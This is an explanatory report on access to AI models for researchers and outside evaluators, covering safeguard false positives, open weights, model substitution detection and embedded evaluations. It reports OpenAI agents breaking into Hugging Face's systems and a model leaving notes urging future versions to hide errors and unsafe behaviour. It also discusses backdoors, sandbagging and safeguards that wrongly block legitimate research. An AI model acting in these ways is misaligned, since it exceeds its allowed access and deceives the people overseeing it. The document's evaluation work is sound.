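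A third commenter reported that Fable 5 blocked anything about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, even for toy models, but on checking found fewer blocked prompts than they remembered. Someone else had used Fable 5 for about two million tokens of interpretability work on small models without trouble, taking care to word requests neutrally. This person suspected that material earlier in the third commenter's conversation had triggered the block.

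These reports show that safeguards sometimes stop legitimate work, but not how often, because the people who had trouble were more likely to reply and had used Fable 5 for only a few days. Experiences may differ partly because tasks differ in length. If a safeguard wrongly blocks 1% of steps, a person asking single questions will rarely notice, but an agent that takes 40 steps would be blocked at least once in about 33% of its runs, assuming that the blocks are independent.

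Blocks can also distort an experiment's results without stopping it. Because Anthropic may pass blocked Fable 5 questions to Opus 4.8, a researcher who does not record which model answered could mistake an Opus answer for a Fable one. This would bias the results, because the errors would affect the most sensitive questions. One commenter triggered a block in the chat application, but not through the API or Anthropic's programming tool, when the model wrote about a brain-like type of neural network. Researchers should therefore report which product they used as well as which model.

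Vetted access would solve part of the problem. Security researchers can apply to the trusted access programmes described earlier, but one commenter knew of no similar programme for loosening the limits on AI research. Developers could add one fairly easily, since they already check the identity and purpose of people who ask for more dangerous abilities.

### The research case for open weights

Some researchers do not want to depend on a developer's permission. Three founders started EleutherAI in July 2020 as an online group for people who wanted to reproduce GPT-3 in the open. The group aims to prevent a handful of companies from being the only ones able to study such models. Its researcher Stella Biderman wrote in a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website that the founders believed OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-3 had stifled research on the technology's capabilities, limitations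 and biases.

EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* gives the main argument for release. Important safety research needs large models because some abilities appear only at scale, and interpretability research needs the model itself. Many well-funded organisations could already build something like GPT-3, so EleutherAI thought that withholding another copy would do little to stop dangerous users and would mainly shut out researchers with little money.

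Black and colleagues acted on this argument in 2022. They published the weights of GPT-NeoX-20B and a partly trained copy from every 1,000 steps of its 150,000-step training, so that researchers could see when an ability appeared. The training data was public too. Other researchers had already used the same data to study GPT-J, an earlier EleutherAI model, and found that it did better at a sum if that sum was common in the data, which suggests that it had partly memorised the answers. With only an API, they could have seen that the model got some sums right, but not how this related to the data. Black and colleagues could not check whether the same was true of GPT-3, because OpenAI kept its training data private.

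Early research reported that showing a model a few worked examples did not help on a large test of factual knowledge, but it tested only GPT-3. Later work found that the examples did help GPT-NeoX-20B and several other open models, which is a reason not to rely on one company's model.

Proponents of structured access argue that researchers can examine a model without possessing it, for example through the arm's-length tests that Shevlane proposed. He argued that keeping the weights private does not have to make the model opaque.

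In principle this answers much of EleutherAI's argument, but the major developers still do not offer the access that Shevlane described as part of their ordinary APIs, more than four years after he proposed it. Until they do, an academic who wants to inspect a large model will usually need one with open weights. Even with a good remote service, the developer could refuse a project or end the service. Researchers who have downloaded the weights do not have this problem, and anyone with suitable hardware can repeat their work years later.

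The argument for open weights is weaker for dangerous models, as EleutherAI acknowledged. It was confident that models of GPT-3's size were not catastrophically dangerous, but it would not have released one of unprecedented size, because nobody could know what such a model could do. Black and colleagues wrote that their case depended on the circumstances of their own release. Few people would now apply that case unchanged to a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws. Giving researchers remote access to such a model's internals is the better option.

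Researchers can't answer every question with open models. They can use one to learn how language models in general store facts or refuse requests, but to find out whether Claude or ChatGPT treats Welsh speakers differently, they have to test Claude or ChatGPT itself.

### When a provider withdraws the model

To repeat an experiment, another researcher needs the same model, but its provider can withdraw it. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users of Codex, its model for writing computer code, three days' notice that it would stop offering the model. About 100 academic papers had used Codex, according to Kapoor and Narayanan's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* (2023). After researchers objected, OpenAI agreed to keep Codex available through its Researcher Access Program, but people who wanted to check a Codex paper had to apply to OpenAI first.

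Providers reduce this problem by offering snapshots, fixed versions with their own names. In August 2023, for example, Anthropic's customers could request either the general name claude-2 or the snapshot claude-2.0. A provider can later switch a general name to a newer version, which suits businesses that want improvements automatically. Researchers are better off using the snapshot's name, because the model behind a general name could change halfway through an experiment.

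Providers eventually retire a snapshot, and the API then rejects requests for it. A team might run an experiment in January, submit the paper in May and publish in December. If the provider retires the snapshot in September, no reader can repeat the experiment on the same model. Some snapshots last much longer, such as the 2023 version of GPT-4 that OpenAI still sold in September 2026. A provider should announce the retirement date when it releases a snapshot, so that researchers can plan around it.

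A developer could still give researchers access to retired models by keeping them on a few machines and running requests perhaps once a week, which would cost much less than an instant service. *Model access for third-parties* criticizes companies for rarely giving outsiders access to retired models. In the meantime, researchers can publish every prompt and answer along with their settings. Others can then check the analysis, although they cannot try new prompts.

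Even with the same snapshot, a second team should look for a similar result over many answers rather than identical answers. If the first team found that a model refused 80% of 500 requests, the second could easily get 77% or 83% by chance. A result of 60% would suggest that the method or the model had changed.

### Detecting a changed or substituted model

A provider can change what customers get without changing the model's name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, distillation, further reinforcement learning, new system prompts (instructions the provider adds before the user's text) and quantization (storing the weights less precisely so the model costs less to run). A company that hosts another developer's model might also replace it with a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that such substitutions hinder reproducible research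 and invalidate benchmark results obtained through third-party APIs.

Researchers have developed several ways to detect these changes from outside. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares answers from an API with answers from a copy that the tester trusts. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the test can measure how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which their characters or tokens match. The tester works out three averages, the similarity between pairs of trusted answers (*A*), between pairs of API answers (*B*), and between a trusted answer and an API answer (*C*). The difference between the two sources is then

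*A* + *B* − 2*C*

If both sources use the same model, all three averages should be about equal. If each is 0.30, the result is 0.30 + 0.30 − (2 × 0.30) = 0. If *C* were 0.22 and the other two stayed at 0.30, the result would be 0.30 + 0.30 − (2 × 0.22) = 0.16. The tester can compare the trusted copy with itself to see how large a difference arises by chance.

*DiFR* also describes a test that needs only one answer to each prompt from the API. The tester collects about 100 answers to the same prompt from a trusted copy and uses that copy's probabilities to rank the API's answer among them. Over many prompts, the ranks should be evenly spread if the models are the same. If they cluster at the unlikely end, the API is probably running something else.

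Both tests work best for open-weight models, because anyone can run a trusted copy. Nobody outside OpenAI has a trusted copy of GPT-6 Astra, but a researcher can save answers from the API at the start of a project and compare later answers with them. This would show whether the model had changed since then, but not whether it was the model OpenAI had advertised in the first place.

Running such checks frequently can be expensive, so newer methods use less text. Chauvin and colleagues request a single token and track the average of the log probabilities that the API reports for it. They use an average because these values vary a little even when the model stays the same. The method can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning and costs about one-thousandth as much as earlier methods, but it only works if the API returns probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*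 avoids this requirement by using only the first token of each answer.

A sensitive test can also raise false alarms. With a 1% false-alarm rate, a researcher who checks an unchanged model every day would get three or four false alarms a year. After an alarm, it makes sense to repeat the test before discarding any data.

Model substitution is harder to detect when a provider does it only occasionally. If a provider sends 5% of requests to a cheaper model, a tester needs 59 answers to have a 95% chance of receiving at least one from the substitute. If it sends 1%, the tester needs 299. In either case, the tester still has to recognise which answers came from the substitute. A legitimate change, such as a new default system prompt, can also make answers look unusual.

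*API-TAIL* uses the difference between these two patterns. It measures each answer's surprise, which is higher when the advertised model gives the answer a lower probability. It then subtracts the surprise of a typical answer and divides by the standard deviation among typical answers. If a typical answer has a surprise of 200 and the standard deviation is 10, an answer with a surprise of 240 scores 4. A new system prompt might raise every score from about 0 to about 1, while occasionally substituting another model would leave most scores near 0 and raise a few to 4. The method needs only text from the API, but the tester must calculate probabilities with the advertised model, which again favours models with open weights.

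A dishonest provider could try to defeat all of these tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* considers providers that recognise benchmark questions and send them to the genuine model, or that randomly mix the genuine model with a substitute. It also discusses special hardware that can prove which software it is running. This would give stronger evidence than any comparison of answers, but providers would have to adopt it. For most researchers, undisclosed updates are probably more common than deliberate fraud, and running the same few prompts at the start and end of each experiment would catch many of them.

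### Did GPT-4 forget the prime numbers?

A test can show that a model has changed without showing what the change means. In July 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. They asked each version whether 500 numbers, such as 17077, were prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become much worse.

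Narayanan and Kapoor replied within days in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%, and one that always answered "not prime" would have scored zero. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried numbers that were not prime, the March version still usually called them prime, while the June version usually called them not prime. On their evidence, neither version could reliably identify primes. The default answer had changed, which looked like a loss of ability because the original test used only primes.

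A balanced test avoids the problem. If a model calls a share *s* of all numbers prime, whatever the numbers are, its accuracy on a set that is half prime is

½ × *s* + ½ × (1 − *s*) = ½

Such a model scores 50% whether it usually answers "prime" or "not prime", so a change in its default answer does not affect its score.

Chen and colleagues later revised their paper to use 1,000 numbers, balanced between primes and composites. The March version scored 84% and the June version 51%. A model that always gave the same answer would score about 50%, which is consistent with the June score but makes the March score hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that the March version nearly always answered "prime". If the revised figures are right, the June version did do worse on this question, though by 33 percentage points instead of 95.

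Even the revised result describes how GPT-4 responded to one prompt, which asked it to think step by step. Chen and colleagues suggested that the June version might have become less likely to do so. A model that skips the intermediate steps can fail a problem it could solve with a different instruction. To show that a model has lost an ability, a researcher would have to try several prompts and, ideally, fine-tune the model on examples of the task.

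Critics could run their own tests because OpenAI still offered both snapshots. If the company had withdrawn the March version, nobody outside it could have tested that version on numbers that were not prime.

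## Giving outside evaluators enough access to judge a model

Critics could correct the claim about GPT-4 and prime numbers after OpenAI had released the model, and the delay did little harm. External evaluators, who test a developer's models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, often need to reach their conclusions sooner. If a new model can break into a power company's network, the developer needs to know before customers get it.

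Evaluators also need a different version of the model from the one customers will use. If the public version refuses to write an exploit, the evaluator still doesn't know whether it can write one, and a jailbreak could remove the refusal. The developer can supply a "helpful-only" version, which it has not trained to refuse, and switch off the classifiers that would block its answers. It can also share the model's raw chain of thought, which helps the evaluator tell whether the model cannot do a task or is avoiding it.

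To make sense of its results, the evaluator also needs to know how the developer ran its own tests. Suppose the evaluator finds that a model completes 10% of a set of hacking tasks, while the developer reports 30%. The developer may have given the model better software tools or more attempts, but the evaluator can't tell without those details. OpenAI once told METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). That is reassuring if true, but readers cannot check it.

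Evaluators also need enough time. Suppose a developer claims that its model succeeds at a certain cyberattack in fewer than 1% of attempts. Confirming this with 95% confidence takes about 300 attempts without a success. If each attempt lasts eight hours and the evaluator can run 20 at once, testing takes five days of running continuously, not counting any attempts that have to be repeated. In 2025 Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in models, less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

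Even a long evaluation has limits. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to learn much about how a model behaves outside the test settings.

### Why outputs are not enough

Testing a model's outputs can prove that it has a dangerous ability, because one working exploit is enough, but a test that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability. Stephen Casper and others argued in 2024 that evaluators cannot audit a model rigorously with black-box access, which lets them see only its outputs. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, apply this argument to tests for dangerous abilities.

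One example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered only by particular text in a prompt. Someone who tampered with the training data might make a model insert flaws into code whenever a prompt contains three particular words in a row. With 50,000 possible words, there are 125 trillion such phrases, and an evaluator who tried a million a day would need more than 300,000 years to test them all.

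An evaluator with white-box access can change the model's activations directly and look for changes that produce the flawed code. It can also search for the trigger using gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect the output. Neither method is certain to work, but the evaluator no longer has to guess phrases one by one.

Deeper access may also help evaluators detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test. A sandbagging model's answers look like those of a weaker model, but its activations might differ, and an evaluator could train a small classifier to recognize the difference.

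Most of the evidence for these methods comes from open-weight models. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluator had tried using white-box access to evaluate a closed model. The methods probably work on closed models too, since these are unlikely to function in a completely different way, but how much they would help is still a guess.

It can also help evaluators to know how the whole product works. In 2025 OpenAI gave the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), this access helped CAISI understand the system's design. CAISI later found two security flaws in the released product. It first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers, but after further analysis it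 built an attack that worked about half the time. CAISI might have found the flaws without early access, but if it had had to stop after its first analysis, it would have reported that they were harmless.

### Three aspects of access and three levels

Developers can mean very different things when they say they gave evaluators access, so Charnock and colleagues divide access into three aspects: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the one before it.

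| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs, chain of thought, versions from earlier in training, helpful-only versions, classifiers on or off | System prompt, tools, dual-use topics in the training data, how the safeguards work and perform, brief statements about the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
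| AL2 | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, classifier responses | Detailed tool settings, full description of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days | Large gains in ability |
| AL3 | All activations and gradients, custom training methods, direct access to the classifiers | Contents of the training data, full test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, rules for staff access | More than 20 business days | Exceptional gains in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

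These levels overlap with the five kinds of research access described earlier, but add the time limit and the developer's internal test results. A developer can mix levels, for example by allowing fine-tuning while revealing little about its training data. Extra information can help evaluators interpret their results sooner. But it cannot fully replace access to the model, because a backdoor may be very hard to find from outputs even with the whole training dataset.

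The time limits don't fit the rest of the scheme well. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators at AL1 have too little time to design their own tests or repeat failed ones, but AL1 and AL2 have the same minimum of 20 business days. Even at AL1, the lowest level, that minimum is at least four times as long as Anthropic gave Apollo and the UK institute with Sonnet 4.5.

Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 achievable now. They point out that companies have already offered outsiders most of its components at one time or another, including fine-tuning, token probabilities and details of classifiers.

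### What the EU Code requires

The levels are partly an attempt to interpret the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires companies that sign it to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Signatories must also give outsiders who monitor a model after release the versions with the fewest safeguards, along with their chains of thought. Evaluation teams must receive the system prompt, training data, test sets and past results where these suit the risk and the testing method.

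The qualifications matter. "Most" evaluations leaves room for shorter ones, and a company could argue that a particular test doesn't require the training data.

The Code describes three standards that could count as appropriate. "Best practice" means what model providers generally accept as the best way to assess and reduce serious risks. "The state of the art" goes further, to the forefront of research and technology, and "more innovative" methods go further still. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative methods.

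This mapping is their own, and they acknowledge that others could read the Code differently. The requirement to supply versions with the fewest safeguards concerns monitoring after release, but they extend it to tests before release because the security risks and costs are probably similar. That is sensible as policy, but a company could argue that the Code would mention tests before release if the requirement covered them. They also had to infer current practice from public documents, which may not mention everything that evaluators received.

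### Security, trade secrets and staff time

Developers have good reasons to limit access. A helpful-only model could help a dishonest evaluator carry out a cyberattack. Someone who studies the classifiers learns how to get past them. An evaluator that works for several companies might also accidentally pass one company's methods to another.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts such problems into seven risks. An outsider might steal the model, reconstruct its abilities, tamper with it or learn to bypass its safeguards. The other three risks can arise even when evaluators are honest: accidental exposure of information, theft of login details, and access that lasts longer than it should. The paper was written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute. It draws on three workshops and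 consultations with 39 experts in all, including evaluators, security specialists and developers' staff. Google, which has an interest in protecting its own models, supported the project.

Hurel and colleagues rate these risks separately for six types of access, from ordinary queries to training data and computing infrastructure. This is better than treating evaluators as either trusted or untrusted. An evaluator that only sends prompts has little opportunity to steal the weights, though someone who stole its login could still reach a model without safeguards.

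A developer can guard against stolen logins by giving each evaluator an account that expires automatically and gives access only to what that person needs. It can log which files evaluators open and what they do on its servers. For the most sensitive material, it can have them work in its offices on its own machines, or keep the model on its servers and let them run their analysis through an API. Charnock and colleagues also discuss secure enclaves, protected computing environments that let people analyse private material without taking a copy. These are still awkward to use, partly because everyone involved has to be online at the same time.

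Confidentiality agreements protect trade secrets, but a broadly worded one could stop an evaluator from reporting a danger. A better agreement defines what evaluators must keep secret, such as the instructions for an attack that still works, and leaves them free to report everything else.

Supervising evaluators also takes up staff time, often just before a release, when a company has little to spare. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms so the two sides don't negotiate from scratch. The AI Evaluator Forum has published such a standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for external evaluations.

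A harder problem is that the developer may keep training the model during the 20 days of testing, so the results may not apply to the version it releases. The developer could pause training, which delays the release, or let evaluators repeat the most important tests on the final version.

### Evaluators inside the company

Some dangers arise long before there is a finished model to test. In July 2026, AI agents inside OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development. The risk also depends partly on whether the company monitors its staff's use of unreleased models and how it responds to warning signs.

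OpenAI also found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An evaluator with access to the released model but not the training records would have had to discover this tendency from the model's behaviour. Developers have sometimes given evaluators access to more than the final version. For an assessment published in July, Apollo compared Sol with pre-release versions, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*.

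In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company with employee-like access. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same on 12 September. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included working with an outside auditor or evaluator.

Anthropic has since given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic also encourages employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a new three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the bottom tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow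 reviews and need permission to publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will look for signs that models try to undermine human control, and Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will examine the quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings, will analyse them during training.

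The table compares two earlier evaluations with three of the new arrangements.

| Evaluation | People and time | Access and information | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo and the UK institute on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | Less than a week | The model before release | Anthropic's system card covers the tests |
| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI, 2026 | Three people, six days on site | More material than the team could read | Public report |
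| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Chosen models, code, training data and results, approved employees | Two public reports, with possible redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents | Public report on released models only, with possible redactions |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | No veto, but narrow redactions |

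OpenAI's arrangements give evaluators much more than a week with a finished model, but they don't fulfil Altman's promise. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's study would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which praises the choice of evaluators, also concludes that the arrangements don't fulfil the promise.

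The rules about talking to staff are a serious weakness. Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest others. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Employees can tell an evaluator which questions it has failed to ask, but few will do so if their employer has to be told first.

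Recent dismissals may make staff more cautious with outside evaluators. OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Either way, a company that invites evaluators in should tell its staff in writing what they may share. Anthropic's instructions to its employees begin to do this.

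OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. That is a fair defence of starting with a pilot, but a weaker one of the limits on conversations, because Anthropic also had no standards to follow and chose looser rules.

### How much six people can check

Even full access is of limited use if the evaluation team is too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a whole AI laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

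The Hugging Face investigation supports him. Its three researchers had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, complained that the agents' reports often left out important details or were wrong and overconfident.

A small team can judge a model's common faults quite well by reading a random sample of transcripts, but to find rare faults it needs good automated searches and enough access to the developer's records to run them. Suppose six people each read 100 transcripts a day for 85 working days, or 51,000 in total. If the model deceives its user in one transcript in 1,000, they should see about 51 cases. If it does so in one in a million, they have only a 5% chance of seeing any.

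### Who pays, who publishes and who gets invited back

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. They are right, because Accenture could lose much more than one contract by publishing a damaging report.

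Evaluators of Anthropic's models must be independent of the company, for example by not holding its shares or taking its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Accenture would not meet that requirement, so the requirement presumably doesn't apply to every evaluator.

Goodfire's position is also awkward. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire declined. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. That work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not treat it as an independent audit.

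Evaluators that refuse developers' money need other funding. Most are nonprofits, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that nobody has settled who will pay for their work.

The right to publish varies even more than the funding. Anthropic cannot block METR's reports, but it can ask METR to remove certain kinds of information only, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR can then describe what it removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

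OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential to the agreement. These explanations show readers roughly where the gaps are, but readers still have to trust Apollo on conclusions whose evidence was redacted at OpenAI's request.

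Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to similar redactions, but cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because risks from internal use were one of the main reasons for placing evaluators inside companies. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceiving OpenAI's staff, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but it could not tell the public. A better rule would delay publication of these results for a fixed period.

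Evaluators also have to consider whether they will get access again. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce's pilot ends in January, so it could be publishing criticism of OpenAI while negotiating for more access. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. These concerns are legitimate, but OpenAI could also use them as excuses to exclude a persistent critic.

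Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined during the pilot. To protect evaluators after the pilot, a developer could commit to several assessments in advance and publish its reasons if it ends the arrangement early.

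## Who decides on access and who can check the decision

Developers make most access decisions, from awarding research credits to choosing outside evaluators. An independent body or a government could make these decisions instead, as the US government did for some models in June 2026. The table compares the three options.

| | Developer | Independent body | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knows the model and its users best | Can recruit experts, but needs the developer's facts about the model | Has secret intelligence about threats, but needs the developer's cooperation |
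| Conflict of interest | Sells the model and may fear the findings | Depends on whoever pays for it | Buys the models and may favour or punish a company |
| Speed | Can close an account in minutes | Probably weeks or months | Stopped two models in an evening and took 18 days to lift the controls |
| Consistency | Each company has its own rules | Can apply one rule to many companies | Can apply one rule to all, but in June 2026 singled out one company |
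| Appeal | Usually to the same company | Could hear appeals against developers | The courts, which are slow |

### The objection to developers as gatekeepers

A developer has tested its model and can watch how people use it, so the developer is well placed to judge risk. As described earlier, Harrington and Vermeulen object that the developer can also favour research that suits its own interests.

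Companies have considerable discretion over who gets access to their models. OpenAI recruited 50 outside researchers to test GPT-4 before its release. It acknowledged that it had favoured English-speaking academics in the United States, Canada and the UK, and later recruited from more regions and fields. Inflection brought in testers for bioengineering because it considered that field high-risk. The UK's AI safety institute had trouble getting models before release, although companies had volunteered to provide them.

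None of this proves that a company rejected a proposal because it feared the result. OpenAI may simply have recruited people its staff already knew.

Shevlane anticipated a broader form of the objection, that structured access centralises power with developers. He replied that using a technology is different from having a say over it. Publishing a model's weights lets everyone use the model but gives nobody power over how others use it. A hospital could download a model that finds software flaws, for example, but it could not stop a criminal from using the same model to attack it. Shevlane therefore distinguishes "democratising" the use of AI from "democratising" control over it. Open release lets many people use a model, but it makes it harder for them to decide together which uses to allow.

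The distinction is sound, but it does little to justify gatekeeping. Customers of a closed model have no vote on its rules either, and they lack the freedom that users of an open model have. In June 2026, everybody who relied on Anthropic's Fable 5 lost access to it in one evening. Nobody could have switched off an open-weight model running on their own machines.

Shevlane also doubts that unrestricted access helps people with little power. Making handcuffs widely available mostly helps the police, because only they have the authority to arrest people. Similarly, an employee can't bring in an AI surveillance system to watch the boss. This argument is persuasive for tools that depend on authority the user already has, but less so for finding software flaws, which a volunteer who maintains an open-source program can do without authority over anyone. Restricting Mythos Preview gave large technology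 companies access before most volunteers.

Shevlane thinks a gatekeeper could also protect people from the powerful by denying its models to governments that want them for political repression. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes what happened when Anthropic tried something similar. The company and the US Department of Defense disagreed about using Anthropic's models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued. A smaller company might not have been able to afford such a dispute.

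Shevlane's more practical reply is that rules can constrain the developers who control access. Governments ban shops from selling alcohol to children, and could likewise ban developers from supplying models for illegal uses. A government or civil society body could also set standards for which users get which model capabilities, and require developers to give outside researchers a minimum level of access.

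This accepts the objection and offers a remedy, but the comparison with alcohol makes the remedy look easier than it is. The drinking age is public, applies to every shop and depends on one fact a customer can prove with an ID card. A rule that developers must admit "trustworthy" researchers would let developers decide who is trustworthy. A rule can bind developers only if it limits their reasons for refusing people and somebody else enforces it.

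### Handing the decision to an independent body

Shevlane suggested a shared hosting platform, a "GitHub for structured access", where people could use developers' models without downloading the weights. Its expert staff would decide who could use which model abilities and check that users followed the rules. This would help university laboratories and small companies that can't afford to build an API and vet applicants themselves. The National Deep Inference Fabric already provides the hosting part for models with public weights.

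A large developer would have little reason to join the platform, because it already has an API and would have to give its model, its most valuable file, to another organisation. A thief who broke into the platform could also steal many companies' models at once. It would be safer for the independent body to decide who gets access while each developer kept its model on its own servers.

Harrington and Vermeulen propose a programme that would vet researchers, distribute API credits and authorise deeper access through a research API or a secure workspace, before and after a model's release. An existing public body such as NAIRR could run it, or the industry could fund a new one. Researchers who monitor a model over time could get continuing access instead of applying again for each project.

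In 2022 Liang and colleagues at Stanford University proposed a review board that would read researchers' proposals and recommend some of them to developers. How much such a board would change depends on who has the final say, and under this proposal the developer could still refuse. Harrington and Vermeulen think the law may have to require access, partly because companies had been reluctant to work with the UK institute. Even an advisory board would be useful if it published its recommendations, because readers could then count how often each company overruled it.

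An independent body would also have weaknesses. Few people know enough to judge these proposals, and many of them work for developers or want access to their models. Reviews would take longer if the body and the developer both had to examine each application. The body also could not easily tell whether researchers were getting the right model. Harrington and Vermeulen warn that a company might supply a slightly different model through a research API, so researchers who want to test a public product should use the public version.

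### Article 40 and the social media platforms

EU law already requires large online platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), this duty applies to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Approved researchers can get data to study "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections.

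To qualify, researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. Civil society groups that do scientific research can qualify too. A national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, then sends the platform a reasoned request. The platform can refuse only if it doesn't have the data, or if providing it would create serious weaknesses in its security or its protection of confidential information.

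A platform therefore can't refuse because a topic is embarrassing or because it would rather support other research. If a similar law covered AI, the exception for confidential information could still be a large loophole, since a developer could call almost anything about a model's internals a trade secret.

A formal right to access has not been enough. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *The Accountability Paradox*, examined how platforms treated researchers from 2018 to 2024. They surveyed the 19 services the EU had designated by then and looked closely at four companies.

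In 2021, X, then called Twitter, let academics in its research programme collect 10 million posts a month. It ended the programme in 2023. At the end of 2024 it was still directing researchers to its ordinary paid plans, which cost up to $5,000 a month for 1 million posts. At that rate, the old allowance would have cost $50,000 a month. X announced a new research API in January 2024 but had given no launch date by December.

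Meta was more accommodating. It closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, but gave approved researchers free access to its replacement, the Meta Content Library. TikTok opened a research API in 2023 with highly selective criteria for access. Reddit began charging $0.24 per 1,000 requests that year, or about $12,000 for 50 million. The EU had not designated Reddit, so its prices are not evidence about compliance with Article 40. All four companies gave their commercial partners extensive access.

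This is good evidence that platforms can keep researchers out despite a legal duty, at least in the law's early years. Burnat and Davidson's explanation for the restrictions is less convincing. They argue that companies reduce scrutiny as they rely more on AI, based on their finding that each restriction came within six months of a new use of AI on the same platform. But large platforms introduce AI features so often that almost any change would fall within six months of one.

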